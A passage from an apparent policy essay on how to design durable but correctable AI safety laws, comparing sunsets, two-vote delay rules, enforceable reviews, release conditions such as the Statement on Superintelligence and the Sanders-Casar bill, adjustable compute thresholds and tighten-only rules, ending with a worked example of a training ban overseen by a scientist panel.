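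Congress passed several of those renewals with little scrutiny. A secret court had accepted the government's view that the power over business records let the National Security Agency collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and many members of Congress did not know this when they voted in 2010 and 2011. Edward Snowden, an agency contractor, revealed the program in June 2013. In November 2014 a bill to end bulk collection got 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the sixty needed. The following June the powers expired, and senators who wanted them back had to bargain. The reform passed 67 to 32 a day later. The expiry date forced a decision that opponents of bulk collection could not otherwise get, but only after the public learned about the program.

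All three powers lapsed in March 2020. Each chamber passed a version of a renewal that spring, but President Trump threatened a veto and Congress never agreed on a text. Investigators could still use the powers in cases that had begun before the expiry date.

Sunsets have also ended safety rules that most legislators wanted to keep, a weakness Madison warned Jefferson about. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew a program that made chemical plants guard substances terrorists might steal. Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the program lapsed. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons expired after ten years, in September 2004. Six months earlier the Senate had voted 52 to 47 to attach a renewal to another bill, but then rejected the whole bill.

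Legislators can renew a law without updating it. The 1965 Voting Rights Act required certain states and counties to get federal approval before changing their election rules. Congress renewed this temporary provision four times, most recently in 2006 by a 98–0 Senate vote, but kept choosing the places with a formula based on data from 1972 and earlier. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula because it was out of date. A compute threshold could become outdated in the same way if legislators found it easier to extend the old number than to agree on a new one.

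An expiry date also gives power to anyone who can hold up the renewal. Texas abolishes its agencies automatically unless the legislature renews them, usually every 12 years. In 2017 the lieutenant governor held back a bill that would have renewed the state medical board, to force a special session on which bathrooms transgender people could use. An AI company's allies could likewise hold up a testing body's renewal to get weaker tests.

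So far the most prominent AI proposals with expiry dates have been limits on regulation, such as the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025. The three federal safety bills have no expiry dates. If legislators wanted a safety rule to expire, they could reduce the risk of an accidental lapse by guaranteeing a simple-majority vote on renewal in both chambers, as Congress has done for some trade agreements. They could also have a weaker rule take effect on the expiry date, for example by replacing a ban with a licensing requirement.

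### Two votes with an election between them

A delay rule requires a legislature to pass the same repeal twice, with a general election between the votes. The election lets voters remove the members who started the repeal before it takes effect. Sweden's 1974 constitution used this method for amendments, with only a simple majority needed each time. New York's constitution requires two successively elected legislatures to approve an amendment before it goes to the voters. Greece's proposed AI clause would have similar protection, plus a supermajority requirement.

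Requiring a second vote after an election addresses the danger of a single reckless vote, which Waldron thought delay could deal with. It also slows useful changes. In 2022 Turkey was holding up Sweden's application to join NATO and demanding tougher action against Kurdish militants. The Swedish parliament had already begun to amend the constitution so that it could restrict groups that support terrorism, but it had to wait until after the September election for the second vote.

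The delay depends on the timing of the first vote. With elections every four years, a majority that votes just after an election must wait almost four years for the second vote, but one that votes a month before an election it expects to win might finish within weeks. Sweden normally required at least nine months between the introduction of a proposal and the election, which gave voters time to hear about it. A minimum gap between the two votes would also help.

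A delay rule in an act of Congress would be as easy to ignore as a three-fifths vote requirement, so it needs the backing of a constitution or a strong convention.

### Reviews that someone can enforce

A mandatory review requires an official to reconsider a rule on a schedule. The official usually advises and legislators decide, so the simplest way to abuse the process is for legislators not to act on the advice. California's annual review of its compute threshold has this weakness.

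The Clean Air Act shows how a review deadline can be enforced. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air pollution limits every five years and lets private citizens sue if the agency misses a deadline. The agency had last revised its limits on particles in 1987. After the American Lung Association sued, a court ordered a new review in 1994, setting the timetable but leaving the science to the agency. In 1997 the agency adopted its first limits on fine particles, which reach deeper into the lungs than coarse ones.

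Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* describes a similar device in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Congress has not passed. An employee punished for reporting an AI danger would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, the employee could go to federal court. A hostile administration could therefore stall for no more than six months. The article concedes that it could still rush out a bad decision before the deadline, though it would then have to defend its reasons in public.

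### Release conditions and the Statement on Superintelligence

Unlike a sunset, a release condition depends on what people have learned and not on the calendar.

The best-known example in AI is a one-sentence statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published it in October 2025, and tens of thousands of people signed it. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and control it, and until there was "strong public buy-in," according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

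The first condition addresses the complaint about error, because new knowledge could end the ban. The second addresses part of the complaint about authority, because later voters would have to approve of superintelligence before anyone built it. But if most voters came to want superintelligence while scientists remained divided, the ban would stay.

Neither condition specifies who decides whether it has been met. Scientists could disagree about whether 70 percent agreement counts as broad consensus, and about whether to survey all AI researchers or only those who work on safety. Companies employ many of the leading researchers and could influence the count. Public support also depends on how pollsters phrase the question. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organizers' own poll found 64 percent agreement with the statement and 5 percent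 support for the status quo, but a question about curing cancer with superintelligence would probably draw a more favorable response to building it. A one-sentence statement can leave these questions open, but a statute has to settle them so that people can tell whether the ban still applies.

Legislators can avoid the problem by making their own action the condition. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop new data center construction until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Those laws would have to cover federal safety reviews, protections for workers and the environment, and community approval, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

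Everyone would know when Congress had passed such a law. The condition adds no legal protection, because any Congress able to pass the safeguards could also repeal the moratorium without them. But it would affect bargaining by giving technology companies a reason to want a safety law, since construction would stay frozen as long as talks failed. The Antarctic mining rules similarly give governments a reason to agree on a replacement before they lift the ban.

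### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill on September 23, 2026. It contains a ban and a pause, and the sponsors treat them differently.

The pause would cover work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

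The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, includes no such condition, and a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the ban permanent. The ban covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A "permanent" statute is one with no expiry date, so a later Congress could repeal the ban in the ordinary way, but it would not have to consider repeal, whatever researchers discovered about safety.

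The pause's condition, that a department has staff and rules, is easy to check but doesn't show that advanced AI is safe. A president who wanted to end the pause could fill the posts quickly and issue lax rules. The president or Senate could also prolong it by leaving the top posts empty, and Congress could do so by withholding the department's budget.

Ending the pause might also free fewer systems than it appears to. The bill forbids any system with a "precursor" trait, such as the capacity to automate AI research, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say today's models already have it. If so, the models the pause was meant to hold until the rules were ready would remain illegal afterward. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against AI systems that build better AI, which would apply until people have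 more control over the situation. That is the beginning of a release condition, though a drafter would have to define "control."

Some sympathetic observers object to making the ban permanent. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and could accept a pause lasting years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a permanent ban imposed by one country. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that even Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future." The sponsors could adopt a condition like the Statement's and keep nearly all of their bill.

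### Fixed principles and adjustable numbers

Legislators can make a principle hard to change while letting officials update the details of how it applies, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its lists of chemicals. For example, the principle might be that nobody may release a model that has not passed independent tests, and officials would decide which models to test and how.

California's SB 1047 shows why numerical thresholds need a faster route to amendment than legislation. The 2024 bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind a leading reasoning system. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that an agency could have updated the definition much faster than a legislature.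 They add that the dollar figure was probably meant to reassure small companies, and earlier drafts had left the definition to a regulator. Adjustable thresholds therefore have a political drawback, because a company can't be sure that the rule will never apply to it.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley, takes a middle course. According to Congress Docket, it sets the threshold for an advanced system at more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Energy Secretary could change the definition by rule only with Congress's approval. Elected legislators would keep control, but the old threshold would stay in place if Congress never voted.

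Under the European Union's method, an update takes effect unless legislators object. Congress cannot simply copy this method, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber cannot veto an executive decision by itself. Both chambers can pass a resolution against an agency's rule, but the president can veto the resolution. An American drafter therefore has to choose between leaving the numbers to officials, whom Congress can rarely overrule, and writing them into a statute that Congress will rarely update.

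A hostile official can also use the numbers to defeat the principle. If the law requires tests for "dangerous" models, for example, the official can set the threshold so high that no model reaches it. Legislators could limit this by restricting the threshold to a range, or by requiring that it always cover at least the five most capable models on the market. The second safeguard needs no updating as models improve, but it would require tests of those five even if none were dangerous, and might not cover a dangerous model ranked below them.

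Some choices are harder to move out of the statute. Winter and Bullock point out that the EU's AI Act regulates models, not the companies that make them, and the regulator cannot change this. It is often unclear whether a modified model is a new one subject to separate duties, and the regulator cannot resolve this by adjusting the compute threshold.

### Rules that are easier to tighten than to loosen

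A legislature can let a simple majority strengthen a rule but require a larger majority to weaken it. This protects the rule from wrongful repeal while still letting the legislature tighten it when the danger grows.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets its members speed up the phase-out of a chemical it already covers by a decision that binds them all without new ratifications. The treaty first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals responsible, by the end of the century. In 1990, as the science grew more alarming, members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

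Under American law, the Energy Department may raise an efficiency standard for household appliances but may not lower one. In January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration raised the standard for central air conditioners by 30 percent. The Bush administration replaced this with a 20 percent increase, and in 2004 a federal appeals court restored the stricter figure. The restriction let a departing administration bind the next one, though Congress could have changed it by statute.

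If majorities change often, a rule that can only be tightened settles at the strictest level any of them wanted. Suppose five successive legislatures prefer compute thresholds of 10²⁶, 10²⁵, 10²⁷, 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. An ordinary statute would end at 10²⁶, while one that can only be tightened would end at 10²⁴, which only one of the five wanted.

The drafter must also define tightening, because a better test might pass some models that failed the old one and fail some that passed it. A clear definition would treat any change as loosening if it allowed something the current rule forbids. But then the stricter procedure would cover most improvements in testing, unless officials had separate power to update the tests. The ballot measure that OpenAI backed in California avoided defining the term by allowing only amendments that furthered the measure's purposes, which would have left judges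 to decide which amendments qualified.

### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, would put off most binding rules. Under their strategy, which they call radical optionality, governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody can predict how, that some government oversight will be unavoidable, and that building the capacity for it takes years.

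To collect information, they would first require companies to publish their safety policies and report more sensitive facts privately to the government, and would protect employees who report dangers. They estimate that the reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Outside audits, government testing and better pay for experts would come next. They think governments should fund a measure even if it has a 95 percent chance of wasting the money, because a 5 percent chance of improving such a large transition would justify the cost.

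They also suggest if-then rules, which a legislature passes now but which take effect only when a stated trigger occurs. For example, a law might require government approval for every new model once tests show that a model can design a dangerous virus. Legislators would decide before a company had billions of dollars at stake, which would reduce the time-inconsistency problem. Someone would still have to certify that the trigger had occurred, and a government that disliked the rule could avoid looking for evidence.

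In the earlier example of option value, waiting was worthwhile only if the legislature learned something and could act on it. Radical optionality helps the legislature learn but does less to help it act, because a bill written in an emergency would still need sixty votes in the Senate and a president's signature. The government's capacity to learn and act also needs protection. The reporting rule collapsed after Trump revoked Biden's order, and under *Slaughter* the president would control a federal testing body that enforces rules. Bullock (2026) concedes that officials could abuse new powers, and that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to justify using them.

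The law professor Peter Salib argues for binding rules now, even flawed ones. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib 2025) responds to critics who feared AI catastrophe but opposed New York's RAISE Act. The version then before the governor would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and take appropriate precautions against disasters that kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Critics complained that words such as "appropriate" were vague and that the state had too few experts to enforce the bill. Salib replies that nearly every law has these faults, and that they count against a bill only if a better one is likely to pass. He saw no sign of one in Congress.

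Eighteen months later, Congress has still not passed a frontier safety law, so Salib's forecast has held up. His argument is weaker where a bad first law makes a better one less likely. Winter and Bullock worry about this because regulatory systems are hard to redirect once companies and officials have adapted to them.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Winter and Bullock praise the New York and California laws, which consist mainly of transparency requirements. They and Salib would disagree about duties to limit what a company builds. Salib's reasoning also depends on later correction, since he expects that Congress could override bad state laws if they multiply. His reasoning therefore supports passing an imperfect rule without entrenching it.

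### One rule under these designs

Suppose a country with elections in November 2028 and November 2032 passes a law in January 2027, and its constitution makes the terms binding.

1. A developer must stop training a model once tests during training show that it can carry out a whole AI research project without people. A testing body chooses the tests and can replace them.
2. Parliament can tighten the law by one vote. To allow training that the law forbids, it must vote twice, at least a year apart, with an election in between.
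3. A panel of nine scientists can replace the ban with a licensing system if six of them certify that developers can keep such models under control.
4. Every two years the panel publishes its findings, and parliament must vote on whether to change the law.

If the rule is right, the delay before repeal is its main protection. After two quiet years, a new majority votes for repeal in March 2029. It cannot vote again until after the November 2032 election, so the ban stands for more than three and a half years, and any evidence of danger that appears in that time can influence voters. But if the old majority had held a first vote in October 2028 and then kept its seats, it could have completed the repeal in October 2029. Opponents could also try to cut the testing body's funding. The drafters can guard against this by forbidding large training runs without a test, so that a budget cut halts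 training instead of letting it proceed untested.

**If the rule is mistaken**, the remedy depends on the mistake. Bad tests are the easiest to fix, because the testing body can replace them in weeks. If models above the danger level turn out to be controllable, six scientists can end the ban without waiting for an election. If models below the danger level prove dangerous, parliament can lower it in a single vote. The worst case is a panel that is too cautious, because parliament then has to use the two-vote route, and patients could wait almost four years for a medicine that a stronger model would have found.

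The design would still do better than a rigid lock under plausible assumptions. Suppose it lowers the chance of wrongful repeal from 30 percent to 15, but lowers the chance that a mistaken rule ends only from 60 percent to 50. If legislators are 70 percent confident in the rule, the design passes the test for entrenchment when the harm of wrongful repeal is more than 0.29 times the harm of keeping a mistaken rule. For the rigid lock, the threshold is 0.69 times. These inputs are guesses, and the test ignores the harm of correcting a mistaken rule slowly.

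If the panel can't agree on whether the condition is met, the law's default applies. Suppose the panel splits five to four in favor of release. Ending the ban takes six votes, so the four opponents can keep it in place. If the law instead ended the ban unless six members certified a continuing danger, any four scientists could end it by declining to certify. The choice of default should depend on whether ending the ban too early or keeping it too long would be harder to repair. Parliament could make the ban easier to end over time by requiring six votes at the first two reviews and five after that. It could also let a court order the panel to decide within 180 days, so that a government couldn't prevent a ruling by leaving seats empty.

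The ban itself could cause a longer deadlock. The scientists need evidence that people can control very capable models, and the law forbids training the models that would provide it. Research on weaker systems would help, but perhaps not enough to persuade six of the nine scientists. Parliament could allow a few supervised training runs in a secure government laboratory, with the results going to the panel. The law would have to cap the number of runs, because a government that wanted such models for its army could call any training run an experiment.
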